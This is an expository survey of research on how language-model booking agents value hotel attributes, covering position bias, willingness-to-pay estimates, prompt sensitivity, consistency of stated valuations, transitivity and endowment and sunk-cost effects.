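All five are small open-weight models, but size alone doesn't explain why they kept choosing the first hotel, because the smaller Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B didn't. Zero temperature doesn't explain it either. At a temperature of 0.7, four of the five still chose the first hotel in 89% to 99% of two-hotel tasks. Qwen3 0.6B fell to 52%, but the hotels' attributes barely predicted its choices, which were close to random.

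The other 23 models passed the check, but a model choosing at random would also pass, because it would pick the first hotel about half the time. Two of the 23, Gemma3 1B and Phi-2 2.7B, showed no meaningful response to price. Others had milder position effects. Mistral-Nemo 12B picked the first hotel 80.7% of the time, while the larger Qwen3 models picked it only about 20% of the time.

A small follow-up used lists of five hotels, where a buyer who ignored position would pick the first about 20% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B picked it 61% of the time. Three models that had passed the earlier check picked it only 2% to 10% of the time, so they seem to avoid the top of a longer list. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (Baig, Gillani and Ali, 2026) also used five hotels and tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On average, first place was worth about $12 a night. Position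 had little effect on most of the models, but with Gemini 2.0 Flash, first place raised a hotel's chance of being chosen by about 26 percentage points.

### Consistency and taste

Among the 21 models that respond to price, the coefficient on log price ranges from −7.02 for GPT-5.4 to −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. If two hotels are otherwise equally attractive and one costs 10% more, GPT-5.4 picks the more expensive one 34% of the time and Qwen3 30B-A3B picks it 49% of the time.

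This alone doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is thriftier, because larger coefficients can mean less noise rather than different tastes, as with the two Lisbon agents whose weights differed tenfold. GPT-5.4 Mini, for example, has a coefficient of −4.56 on price and about 4.05 on the review score, while Qwen3 8B has −0.55 and 0.58. Given a $200 hotel and a $250 hotel that scores one point higher, both models usually choose the higher-scoring one, but GPT-5.4 Mini does so 95% of the time and Qwen3 8B only 61%.

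Dividing one coefficient by the other removes this difference in scale. Kireyev expresses the ratio as willingness to pay for one review point at a price of $250:

$$\mathrm{WTP}=\frac{\beta_{\text{review}}}{|\beta_{\ln p}|}\times \$250 .$$

The formula needs a reference price because, with log price, an extra dollar matters less on an expensive room than on a cheap one. The formula gives $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $263 for Qwen3 8B. Given the margins of error, the two models may well have the same preference.

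Kireyev's main finding is that more capable models choose more consistently but show no clear tendency to pay more or less. Across the 18 models with scores on a public capability index, capability correlated at 0.63 with how well the logit model fit a model's choices and at 0.71 with the size of the price coefficient. It had no significant correlation with willingness to pay.

"Consistently" here means that a simple formula predicts a model's choices well. A model that followed a complicated but stable rule would therefore look inconsistent. The measure doesn't show how often a model's answer to the same prompt changes, because at zero temperature the answer normally stays the same.

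The other half of the finding is also weaker than it sounds, because 18 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Comparisons within model families suggest there may be one. GPT-5.4 would pay $107 for a point, GPT-5.4 Mini $222 and GPT-5.4 Nano $500. The smaller model also pays more in the GPT-4.1, Phi-3 and Phi-4 families, and Gemma3 27B pays less than the 4B and 12B versions. The exception is Qwen3, where the amount rises from $127 for the 4B model to $511 for the 30B-A3B, although the 30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time. A developer who switches to a smaller, cheaper model from the same family may therefore get an agent that spends more of its users' money.

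Models from the same developer were also no more alike in their favourite hotel chains than models from different developers. Eleven of the 23 models preferred all five big chains to otherwise similar independents, but only seven did once Kireyev controlled for neighbourhood. Baig and colleagues, who described a hotel only as part of "a major international hotel chain", found a small penalty of about $7 a night for chains. The models may therefore be responding to particular names rather than to chains in general, although the two studies mostly tested different models.

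### A rate, not a price limit

Willingness to pay is a marginal rate, so it holds only for small changes. At $250, GPT-5.4 Nano's rate of $500 a point makes a tenth of a point worth about $50. It doesn't follow that a full point is worth exactly $500. The calculation that turned the ACES weights into price changes also gives the rise that would exactly offset a full point on a $250 room:

$$\text{offsetting rise}=250\left(e^{\mathrm{WTP}/250}-1\right).$$

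| Model | Price coefficient | WTP per point (95% interval) | Exact offsetting rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | −5.71 | $68 (59–78) | $78 |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.02 | $107 (94–121) | $134 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −4.75 | $139 (122–157) | $186 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | −4.56 | $222 (203–246) | $358 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.55 | $263 (220–321) | $466 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −2.47 | $500 (446–572) | $1,597 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | −0.40 | $511 (414–677) | $1,680 |
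| Phi-4 Mini | −0.76 | $1,071 (819–1,574) | $17,882 |

*PriceBench estimates from Kireyev. The last column applies the formula above to the third.*

Phi-4 Mini's choices can't sensibly be taken to mean that it would pay nearly $18,000 extra for a better-reviewed room. The most expensive hotel in the test cost $1,650, so the last three rises all go beyond any price the models were shown. Phi-4 Mini's coefficient on the review score is 3.26, close to GPT-5.4's 3.00, which means the two models react about equally to a better score. Almost the whole gap in willingness to pay comes from Phi-4 Mini's weak response to price, so its $1,071 reflects indifference to price more than a taste for quality.

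A linear formula fits the eight most price-sensitive models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, better than the log formula does. In the linear formula, an extra dollar matters as much at $100 as at $800, so the marginal rate and the exact offset are the same. Switching to it barely changes the ranking, but it raises the ratio of the highest willingness to pay to the lowest from 16 to 31.

The models can also be compared without such a formula, by the average price of the rooms they booked. In the two-hotel tasks, it was $247 a night for GPT-5.4 and $393 for Phi-4 Mini. A company that booked rooms like these without telling the agent what to look for would pay, on average, $146 more per night with Phi-4 Mini than with GPT-5.4.

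### Rankings hold, dollar amounts don't

Kireyev retested six models with four changes to the prompt: giving the hotels as structured data (JSON), putting the price first, asking the model to book for a "value-conscious" client, and asking it to reason in writing before choosing.

| Model | Original | JSON | Price first | Value-conscious client | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B | $70 | $43 | $98 | $215 | $37 |
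| Qwen3 4B | $128 | $203 | $134 | $150 | $56 |
| Gemma3 27B | $209 | $228 | $241 | $632 | not run |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $253 | $173 | $427 | $176 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $619 | $465 | $748 | $281 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | no estimate | $1,406 | $1,063 | $147 |

*Willingness to pay for one review point at $250, from Kireyev. The first column differs slightly from the main estimates because it uses fewer tasks.*

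The models' ranking stayed mostly the same when the prompt changed. Rank correlations with the original prompt were at least 0.89 for the first three changes and 0.70 for written reasoning. The amounts the models would pay changed a lot, and Phi-4 Mini's fell from $1,020 to $147 when it reasoned in writing. Its price coefficient doubled and its review coefficient dropped by about two-thirds, so it went from paying the most among the five models retested this way to ranking in the middle.

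Written reasoning lowered willingness to pay in all five. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) similarly found that GPT-4 was more patient in choosing between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later when it explained its thinking first. The agents in ACES and ABxLab also wrote out their reasoning before choosing. For agents like those, the last column of the table is a better guide than the headline figures, which come from models that answered with one letter.

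In PriceBench, a value-conscious client raised willingness to pay for quality in all six models and made four of them less sensitive to price. This is odd, because in ACES, telling models that the user was price-sensitive made them much more sensitive to price. "Value" can mean good quality for the money as well as a low price, and the models apparently responded to the first meaning. A user who asks for "value" but wants a low price could end up with a more expensive room.

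Adding a third hotel also left the ranking largely intact (the price coefficients had a rank correlation of 0.88), but it changed the size of the coefficients. According to *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents*, an earlier project page for PriceBench, GPT-5.4's coefficient shrank from −7.02 to −4.91, while Qwen3 30B-A3B's grew from −0.40 to −2.20. A model that looks almost indifferent to price on one booking page may therefore respond clearly to it on another.

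Baig and colleagues found more stability when they averaged across models. Presenting the hotels as web search results changed no attribute's effect by more than 1.3 percentage points, and the ratio of the rating effect to the price effect was nearly the same at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. But averages can hide changes in individual models, which matters because a user's agent runs on only one model.

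### Room features in Hong Kong

*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* applies the same method to features of a hotel room, with a closer human comparison. The room features come from a 2015 experiment in which Masiero and colleagues asked guests of a Hong Kong hotel to choose between rooms costing HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 240 such choices, in both orders.

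| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 352 | 240 | 252 | 771 |
| Access to the hotel club | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 | 437 |
| Beer and wine in the free minibar | 421 | 258 | 161 | 226 |
| Free smartphone | 1,273 | 378 | 159 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,425 | 730 | 421 | 122 |

*Willingness to pay is in Hong Kong dollars. The model figures are averages of the two orders reported in* Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?

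All three models paid much more than the guests for the club and for free cancellation, and much less for the view. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the guests on most features. The researchers also tried four smaller models but dropped them because these models often took the first room regardless of what it offered, and some appeared to prefer higher prices.

Averaging the two orders hides some instability. When the researchers swapped the rooms, Llama's value for the view fell from HK$511 to HK$193 and GPT-4o's rose from HK$116 to HK$365, while Gemini's barely moved. When they reworded the descriptions, Gemini was again the steadiest and Llama the least steady, and Llama's values were sometimes negative. Quoting prices in US dollars mattered less than the researchers had expected, although it raised GPT-4o's value for the club.

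The length of a description mattered more. Removing the explanation that the club serves breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the value of club access for all three models. This isn't clearly a bias, since a guest who doesn't know that breakfast is included should also pay less. A longer description of the harbour, which mentioned sunsets and the boats of famous people, nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. This response is harder to defend, and a hotel could write such a sentence for free.

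Information about the user produced the largest shifts. When the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini always took the cheaper room. When the user was on a business trip and the company was paying for everything, Gemini's value for the club rose from HK$849 to HK$92,562, nearly 29 times the price of the most expensive room. As with Phi-4 Mini, the number is so large because it comes from dividing by a price coefficient close to zero. Giving price so little weight may not be a mistake here, because the user wasn't paying.

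Past bookings are a less reliable signal. Three examples of the user choosing the more expensive room multiplied the value of the club by between 6 and 10. One clear example of the user choosing the cheaper room lowered every value for Llama and Gemini, as intended, but raised most of them for GPT-4o. Given both the business traveller and three expensive past choices, Gemini began to prefer higher prices for their own sake. A travel site that gives an agent a customer's booking history should therefore check how the history changes the agent's choices.

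### Do the models pay more than people would?

Kireyev compares the PriceBench results with published research on hotel guests by converting each finding to the dollar value of one extra review point on a $250-a-night room. Studies of how posted prices vary with review scores imply $2 to $22, and models of real bookings imply $0 to $61. Among the 20 language models with reliable estimates, the median is $269, and even the lowest value, $68 for Gemma2 9B, is above the human range. The average across models in Baig and colleagues' study is also above it, at about $79 when converted to the same ten-point scale.

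The comparison is loose because no people did the PriceBench tasks. Posted prices depend on what hotels charge as well as on what guests would pay, and people booking online spend their own money and rarely see every attribute of two hotels side by side. The Hong Kong comparison avoids some of these problems, because guests and models faced the same room features and neither paid for anything. In that comparison, the models were willing to pay more than people for some features and less for others, so the evidence doesn't support a general rule that models overpay for quality.

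Human averages matter less for an agent that buys for one user than for a model that imitates customers, and models imitate customers poorly. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024) studied vaccine preferences in *Large Language Models for Market Research* and found that mixing model-generated answers with real ones distorted the estimates, and that adding more generated answers didn't help.

### What a model infers from a price

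All these estimates assume that changing a room's price changes nothing else about it. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, show that this assumption can fail. They gave GPT-4o mini the price of a grocery product, varied from zero to twice the normal level, and asked it to fill in details they had left out. When the price was higher, the model filled in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product, and a longer time until the product expired.

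They then asked the model whether it would buy each of 40 products at each price, and put the same questions to about 1,000 Americans. People bought less as prices rose, but the model bought more at first and then less, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous question. "The price is $5" could mean that someone set the price at $5 as an experiment, or that the shop happens to charge $5. In causal notation, the probability of buying is $P(\text{buy}\mid do(\text{price}))$ in the first case and $P(\text{buy}\mid\text{price})$ in the second. In ordinary shops, a high price goes with things such as better quality or an expensive neighbourhood, and a model trained on ordinary text will tend to assume them.

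Supplying the missing details helps only up to a point. When the prompt included a competitor's price, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and otherwise refused, which real shoppers don't do. Telling the model that the price was random worked better, reducing the error for every model tested by between 1% and more than 60%.

In a hotel booking, the same inference would make willingness to pay look too high. Suppose a model's price coefficient would be −2 if price affected only what it pays, but the model also infers from a higher price that the room is better, which adds 1.5. The measured coefficient is then −0.5. If the coefficient on the review score is 1, the formula gives $500 a point, although the model's actual trade-off is $125 a point.

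PriceBench leaves the model less to guess than Gui and Toubia's grocery prompt does, because it shows both prices and ten attributes of each hotel. But it doesn't tell the model that the prices are random, and some results suggest that models inferred other things about a hotel from its price. For example, GPT-5.4 Nano preferred hotels in the second-cheapest tenth of prices to those in the cheapest tenth, other things being equal. It may have treated the lowest prices as a sign that something was wrong with the rooms.

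Kireyev aims to measure how models buy, not to imitate people, so what a model infers about a room from its price is part of the behaviour. A real booking agent will make the same inference, so a hotel can use the measured coefficients to predict how raising its price will affect its bookings. The coefficients are a poorer guide to how the model would trade its user's money against quality if it knew that the price revealed nothing about the room.

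## Do a model's valuations fit a single utility function?

Kireyev used thousands of bookings to infer what models would pay for a better hotel. A developer can get a figure much faster by asking the model for one, and some recommendation systems already do roughly this. The user describes what they want, a language model puts numbers on the options, and the software fits a utility function to those numbers and picks the best option. This works only if the model's answers agree with one another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, August 2026) tested six models on flights, apartments and hotels. None of the six answered as if each item had one fixed dollar value to the user.

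### Two questions with one answer

Ford and colleagues gave each model a short description of a user and asked for valuations in two ways. In an item question, the model gives the most the user would pay for one item, such as a particular flight. In a comparison question, it is shown two priced offers and gives the amount to add to the second price to make the user indifferent between them. A negative answer means the second offer would have to be cheaper.

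Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay at most $240 for flight A, which costs $200, and at most $380 for flight B, which costs $300. Flight A leaves the user a surplus of $40 and flight B a surplus of $80. If the price of flight B rose by $40, the surpluses would be equal, so the model's answer to the comparison question should be $40.

The same reasoning works for any two offers. Let $U(x)$ be the dollar value of item $x$ to the user, compared with buying nothing. The most the user would pay is the price $v$ at which buying is no better than not buying, so

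$$U(x)-v=0,\quad\text{and therefore}\quad v=U(x).$$

If item $x$ costs $p$ and item $y$ costs $q$, the answer $r$ to the comparison question must make the two surpluses equal:

$$U(y)-(q+r)=U(x)-p,\quad\text{and therefore}\quad r=[U(y)-q]-[U(x)-p].$$

Both terms on the right come from the item questions, so a model's answers to those determine what its answer to the comparison question should be. The derivation assumes that utility is value minus price, which economists call quasi-linear utility. This test is stricter than transitivity, because a model can rank all the offers without a cycle and still give inconsistent dollar amounts.

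If the model instead answered −$20, a program using the item questions would book flight B, and a program using the comparison question would book flight A.

The price differences a model gives when comparing flights must also add up. If flight B is worth $25 more to the user than an intermediate flight M, and M is worth $15 more than flight A, then B must be worth $40 more than A.

### What the six models answered

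The audit covered 19 flights, 21 apartments and 3 hotel rooms, with three users for each type. For example, one traveller mainly wanted a low fare and another a short trip. Each model answered each of 300 questions 15 times, always in a fresh conversation, for a total of 4,500 answers per model.

For each of the nine users, Ford and colleagues searched for the dollar values that best reproduced a model's average answers. Each item could have any value, so a poor fit can't come from a wrong formula for how much an hour of travel or a square foot is worth. They then simulated a model with exactly those values and equally noisy answers, to see how much misfit chance alone would produce.

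| Model | Misfit: flights | Misfit: apartments | Misfit: hotels | Users for whom one set of values failed | Opposite choices, of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 9 of 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 9 of 9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 9 of 9 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 9 of 9 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 9 of 9 | 5 |
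| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 4 of 9 | 1 |

*Results from Ford and colleagues. Misfit is the typical gap between a model's average answers and the best-fitting values, as a percentage of the average price. The last column counts pairs of offers for which the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.*

All six models failed the joint test, which requires one set of values to work for each of the nine users. Qwen 3.6 27B passed for five users because its answers were so noisy that chance could have produced much of the misfit. It wasn't more coherent than the other models, and its misfit on flights was the largest of the six.

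The misfit understates the disagreement between the two kinds of answer, because the fitted values spread that disagreement across all the answers. In the flight example, the answers of $240, $380 and −$20 are inconsistent by $60, but the best-fitting values, $260 for flight A and $360 for flight B, miss each answer by only $20.

The misfit was far larger for hotels, but this doesn't show that models value hotels less consistently. The three rooms differed only in star rating (0.5, 2.8 or 5), and each appeared at $100, $550 and $1,000 a night. The fit therefore had only 3 adjustable values to match 23 answers, compared with 19 values for 38 answers on flights. Travellers are also unlikely to meet some of the offers, such as a half-star room at $1,000.

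When Ford and colleagues compared the two kinds of question, the answers differed by more than chance in 42% to 88% of the 48 pairs. The disagreement reversed the choice in 2.1% to 12.5% of pairs. For Claude Opus 4.8, five of the six reversals were on flights. So in most cases a program would book the same option whichever question it used, but it could be badly wrong about how much better that option was, which matters when an agent has to decide whether to pay for an upgrade.

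Chains of comparisons caused fewer reversals, at most 4 in 96. But the errors grew as the researchers split one change, such as a shorter flight or a larger apartment, into more steps. The sum of GPT-OSS 120B's answers for the steps differed from its answer for the whole change by an average of 8.3% of the price with two steps and 36.2% with 16. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap grew from 5.7% to 17.1%. These averages are rough because they cover only four chains. If a model's values for the steps add up to more than its value for the whole change, a seller could profit by offering an upgrade in stages.

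### When a rational user would fail the audit

A user with a tight budget can rationally give two answers that disagree. Suppose someone has $300 for one night and values a plain room at $300 and a luxurious one at $380. If asked the most they would pay for each room, they would say $300 both times, which suggests that the rooms are worth the same to them. But if both rooms cost $100, they would pay up to $80 more to get the luxurious one.

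Quasi-linear utility rules out a binding budget, but one of the three apartment hunters had something like one, wanting more space "while still staying within a reasonable rental budget". This user produced the largest misfit of the three for five of the six models, so some of the failures may reflect a sensible reading of the user's situation. A budget does not explain the failures for flights well, because most prices were moderate and no description mentioned a limit.

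No people took part in the audit. Ford and colleagues note that people's stated willingness to pay also depends on how a question is framed, so the models may be no less consistent than the users they stand in for. The audit also cannot identify which of two conflicting answers is closer to what the user wants, and a model could pass it with values that its user would reject.

The models stated prices but never bought anything. An agent's choices between products may be more or less consistent than the prices it states.

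### Stable rankings and unstable strengths

Other evidence suggests that models rank options more reliably than they judge how much better one is than another. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. The rankings were almost perfectly transitive, but a model could value the same investment differently when its position changed. Adding a third investment worse than both others could also change how strongly a model preferred one of those two. These shifts changed the choice only when the model was close to indifferent.

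To test the strength of preferences as well as their order, researchers use stochastic transitivity, which applies the idea of transitivity to choice frequencies. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 80%, the larger of the two frequencies:

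$$p_{AC}\ge\max(p_{AB},\,p_{BC})\quad\text{whenever } p_{AB}\ge\tfrac12 \text{ and } p_{BC}\ge\tfrac12 .$$

A chooser must satisfy the strong version if it gives each option one score and adds independent noise from the same distribution to each score. The chance of picking one option over another then depends only on the gap between their scores, and the gap from A to C is the sum of the gaps from A to B and from B to C. The logit choice model works this way and predicts 90% here.

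A sensible shopper can still violate strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose two sites offer the same hotel room, one at €120 and the other at €125, and the shopper always picks the €120 offer over the €125 one. When the alternative is a quite different hotel, they pick the €125 offer 60% of the time and the €120 offer 62% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require 100% for the €120 offer, because it always beats the €125 one. But a €5 saving settles the choice only when nothing else differs. Something similar may explain why Claude Sonnet 4 almost never missed a 1% discount among otherwise identical listings in ACES, although its logit weights predicted that it would usually miss it.

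### Several orderings in one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, September 2026) tested strong stochastic transitivity on seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks, none of which involved purchases: which joke is funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life.

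The researchers measured how far each model's choice frequencies fell short of the strong condition. They compared this shortfall with the one in simulated choices from a chooser with one score per item plus noise. In nearly every combination of model and task, the real shortfall was too large to be sampling noise. It remained when they analyzed one prompt wording and one order of presentation at a time. In the car task, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

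With this much data, even trivial violations are statistically significant. When Qwen 3.6 35B compared cities, the typical shortfall exceeded the simulated one by only 0.0002. For OLMo 3 7B in the car task, the difference was 0.092, or about nine percentage points in the average triple.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may hold several orderings, each of them transitive, and use a different one from one answer to the next. Such a mixture can produce a cycle. Suppose a model uses each of these three orderings a third of the time:

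- tea, coffee, cocoa
- coffee, cocoa, tea
- cocoa, tea, coffee

It then picks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea, each two-thirds of the time. Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in the eighteenth century.

To look for such orderings, the researchers fitted a mixture of up to five logit models:

$$P(i\text{ over }j)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right].$$

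Here $\pi_k$ is how often the model uses ordering $k$, $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item $i$ in that ordering, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance that the model chooses between the two items at random. The mixture, fitted to four-fifths of the pairs, predicted the rest at least as well as a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains in the car and half-life tasks.

One ordering was enough in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while DeepSeek-R1 14B needed almost five for the car task. The highest counts are uncertain because the method became unreliable at five orderings in trials on simulated data.

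A model can produce several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and forty-first in its main one. Cities have only one correct order by size, so the different placements reflect confusion about Denver's size. A shopping agent that was uncertain about a brand's quality could likewise appear to have two sets of preferences.

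The mixture also doesn't explain some of the violations. It needed only one ordering for Gemma 4 31B in the car task, but the model still violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than chance. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between related comparisons could produce similar patterns. Their mixture has no term for presentation order, so it could fit an order effect as an extra ordering.

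Earlier evidence from choices between gambles supports the same conclusion. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) found that a mixture of transitive orderings described nine of ten Llama models better than a single ordering did. The exception was Llama 3 70B Instruct.

A stricter test in November 2026 found little support for mixtures of orderings. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse and read the probability of each answer directly from the model. Each model completed 12 sets of comparisons. In 60% of the 60 sets, the model followed a single ordering at least half the time for every pair. Only 22% of the sets fitted any mixture of orderings. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a single ordering and 5 fitting a mixture.

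A model's choices can fit a single ordering but not a mixture of orderings, or the reverse, because the two tests allow different kinds of inconsistency. Suppose a model always picks A over B and B over C, but picks A over C only half the time. A single ordering fits, because that test allows errors in up to half of the choices. A mixture doesn't fit, because every ordering in it must put A above C. If the model instead picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 40% of the time, a mixture can fit but no single ordering can, because the model usually picks A over B, B over C, and C over A.

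The two studies are compatible because Wasson and colleagues tested whether the mixture reproduced every probability exactly, while Chawla and colleagues tested only whether it predicted better than one ordering. The studies also used different models and tasks.

Wasson and colleagues also found that averaging can create an ordering that a model never follows. When they averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, the results for four of the five models fitted both a single ordering and a mixture. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, the averaged ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. The hotel studies also average over both orders of presentation, so the preferences they report may not describe what an agent does with any one list.

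### Preferences that don't motivate

A single utility function can still predict a model's choices very well. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (June 2026), Zhou and Ackerman asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, to choose between pairs of outcomes. There were four types of outcome: political policies, and lives saved among people of different religions, people of different nationalities, or animals of different species. The researchers fitted one utility function for each model and type of outcome. Overall, these functions predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and each predicted at least 88.9%.

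They then tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it preferred. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese text into English. The prompt said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won a competition. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models judged the two entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

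The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable gain, and larger differences in utility didn't produce one. But the models could do better work. When the prompt stressed the importance of performing well, the entry won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable gain in 25 of the 28 combinations.

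In the forum discussion *do llms have desires*, a reader questions how realistic it is to tell a model that lives depend on an essay. A model that doesn't believe the prize is real has no reason to try harder for it. But the prizes did have some effect, since entries written for a sponsor that would fund something harmful won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no prize at stake.

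### Good prediction, imperfect transitivity and weak motivation

These findings are compatible because they come from different measures. Suppose a model picks A over B 95% of the time, B over C 95% of the time and A over C 80% of the time. The ranking A, B, C matches the model's usual choice in every pair and predicts 90% of individual choices correctly. But the model violates strong stochastic transitivity, which requires it to pick A over C at least 95% of the time. Predictive accuracy depends on which option the model picks, and it can be high because most pairs in a varied list are easy to predict. Strong stochastic transitivity also depends on how often the model picks each option.

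A utility function summarises choices between options, but it doesn't imply that the chooser will make an effort to bring about the preferred one. Economists usually assume that a person who would pay for an outcome would also work for it, but the writing experiment found no such link in these models.

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied five models with consistent preferences. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' donation advice and refusals followed those preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. The weak link to task performance matters less for a buying agent than it may seem, because buying is a choice between options, and recommending a hotel is closer to advising on a donation than to writing a better essay. But a model's preference for a hotel chain gives little reason to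 expect it to search longer or bargain harder for a room there.

Of the studies discussed here, only the audit by Ford and colleagues concerns things that people buy. The others concern investments, gambles, jokes, facts, moral dilemmas, policies and lives saved. In the Apple Watch experiment, neither GPT-6 Luna's nor DeepSeek V4 Flash's choices fitted a single ranking of the products or any mixture of rankings.

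Preferences estimated in one setting may still help predict choices in a similar one. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied games in which a player's own gain conflicts with the good of the group or the environment. Standard preference tests did not consistently predict how models played. Estimates of a model's preferences and typical errors, based on its play in one game, did help predict its play in the others. If purchases work the same way, a travel site that wants to predict what its agent will book should estimate the agent's preferences from realistic bookings, not from the prices the agent states when asked.

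## Endowment, sunk-cost and decoy effects

Psychologists have spent decades documenting how people, too, break the rules of the utility model. A language model trained on human writing may have picked up the same habits, in which case developers could use research on human shoppers to decide where to look for mistakes. The evidence is mixed. Small models show a reversed endowment effect, a larger one shows no sunk-cost effect, and researchers have hardly tested the decoy effect on recent shopping agents.

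### Buying and selling the same mug

The most someone would pay for a mug and the least they would accept for it should be nearly equal, because both measure what the mug is worth to them. If utility is value minus price, the two are exactly equal. A person who values the mug at $6 gains by buying it for less than $6 or selling it for more. With other utility functions, the two can differ because owning the mug makes the person slightly richer, but the difference is tiny for something so cheap.

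The endowment effect is people's tendency to ask more for an object they own than they would pay to get it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler demonstrated this effect in 1990.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, asked open-weight models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families to price everyday goods such as a plain white mug, a notebook and a travel umbrella. In one version, the model had just been given the item and stated the lowest price it would accept. In the other, it didn't own the item and stated the highest price it would pay. Without any emotional prompting, every model they tested gave lower selling prices than buying prices, the reverse of the human pattern.

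| Question put to Qwen3-4B | Average price |
|---|---|
| Most it would pay | $7.89 |
| Least it would accept, having just been given the item | $5.17 |
| Least it would accept, having bought the item and now wanting to get rid of it | $3.84 |
| Least it would accept, having received the item as a gift that someone else wants to buy | $4.13 |

*Endowment results from Tak and colleagues, with step-by-step reasoning switched on.*

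The last two rows test whether the model set low selling prices because it interpreted selling as clearing out unwanted things. If so, wording that ruled this out should have raised the price above $5.17, but the gift version lowered it. Tak and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful name a fair price instead of holding out for a higher one. The models may also be recalling what shops charge for new goods and what people usually accept for things they resell.

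For an agent that trades, the reversed gap is worse than the human one. Someone with the human bias passes up some good deals but doesn't lose money on the deals they make. An agent that traded at Qwen3-4B's average prices would buy an item for $7.80 and sell it back for $5.20. A dealer could repeat this and make $2.60 each time, which is another example of a money pump. These are only stated prices, though, and the model never traded. An agent that only buys would avoid this particular loss, but one that also resold its user's old phone might not.

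### Money already spent

Suppose an agent has paid a non-refundable €20 deposit on a hotel room, with €110 still to pay, and then finds an equally good room for €100. The agent should switch, because the deposit is gone either way and switching saves €10. People often stay with the first option to avoid "wasting" what they have spent, a tendency called the sunk-cost effect.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested the sunk-cost effect on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model decided whether to continue a failing project, and the prompt either included or omitted a sentence about earlier investment. In people, mentioning the investment raises the share who continue by about 35 percentage points. In gpt-oss-120B, the difference was exactly zero in nine of twelve conditions and at most 1.9 points in the other three, with 160 answers per condition.

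A model's training data may include descriptions of the experiment, so Bose varied the prompt and the scenario to test for recognition. The prompt either named the psychological effect or presented the task as routine work. The scenario was either the textbook one or an invented one with the same structure. A model that was reproducing the published human result should show the effect mainly when the prompt named it or used the textbook scenario. A model that gave the approved answer because it recognised the experiment should do worse when the scenario was invented and the effect was not named.

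| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a group's wrong answer | 37 | 0.0 | 83.3 | 0.0 | 39.2 |
| Framing | 50 | 2.0 | 61.9 | 1.9 | 78.7 |
| Sunk cost | 35 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

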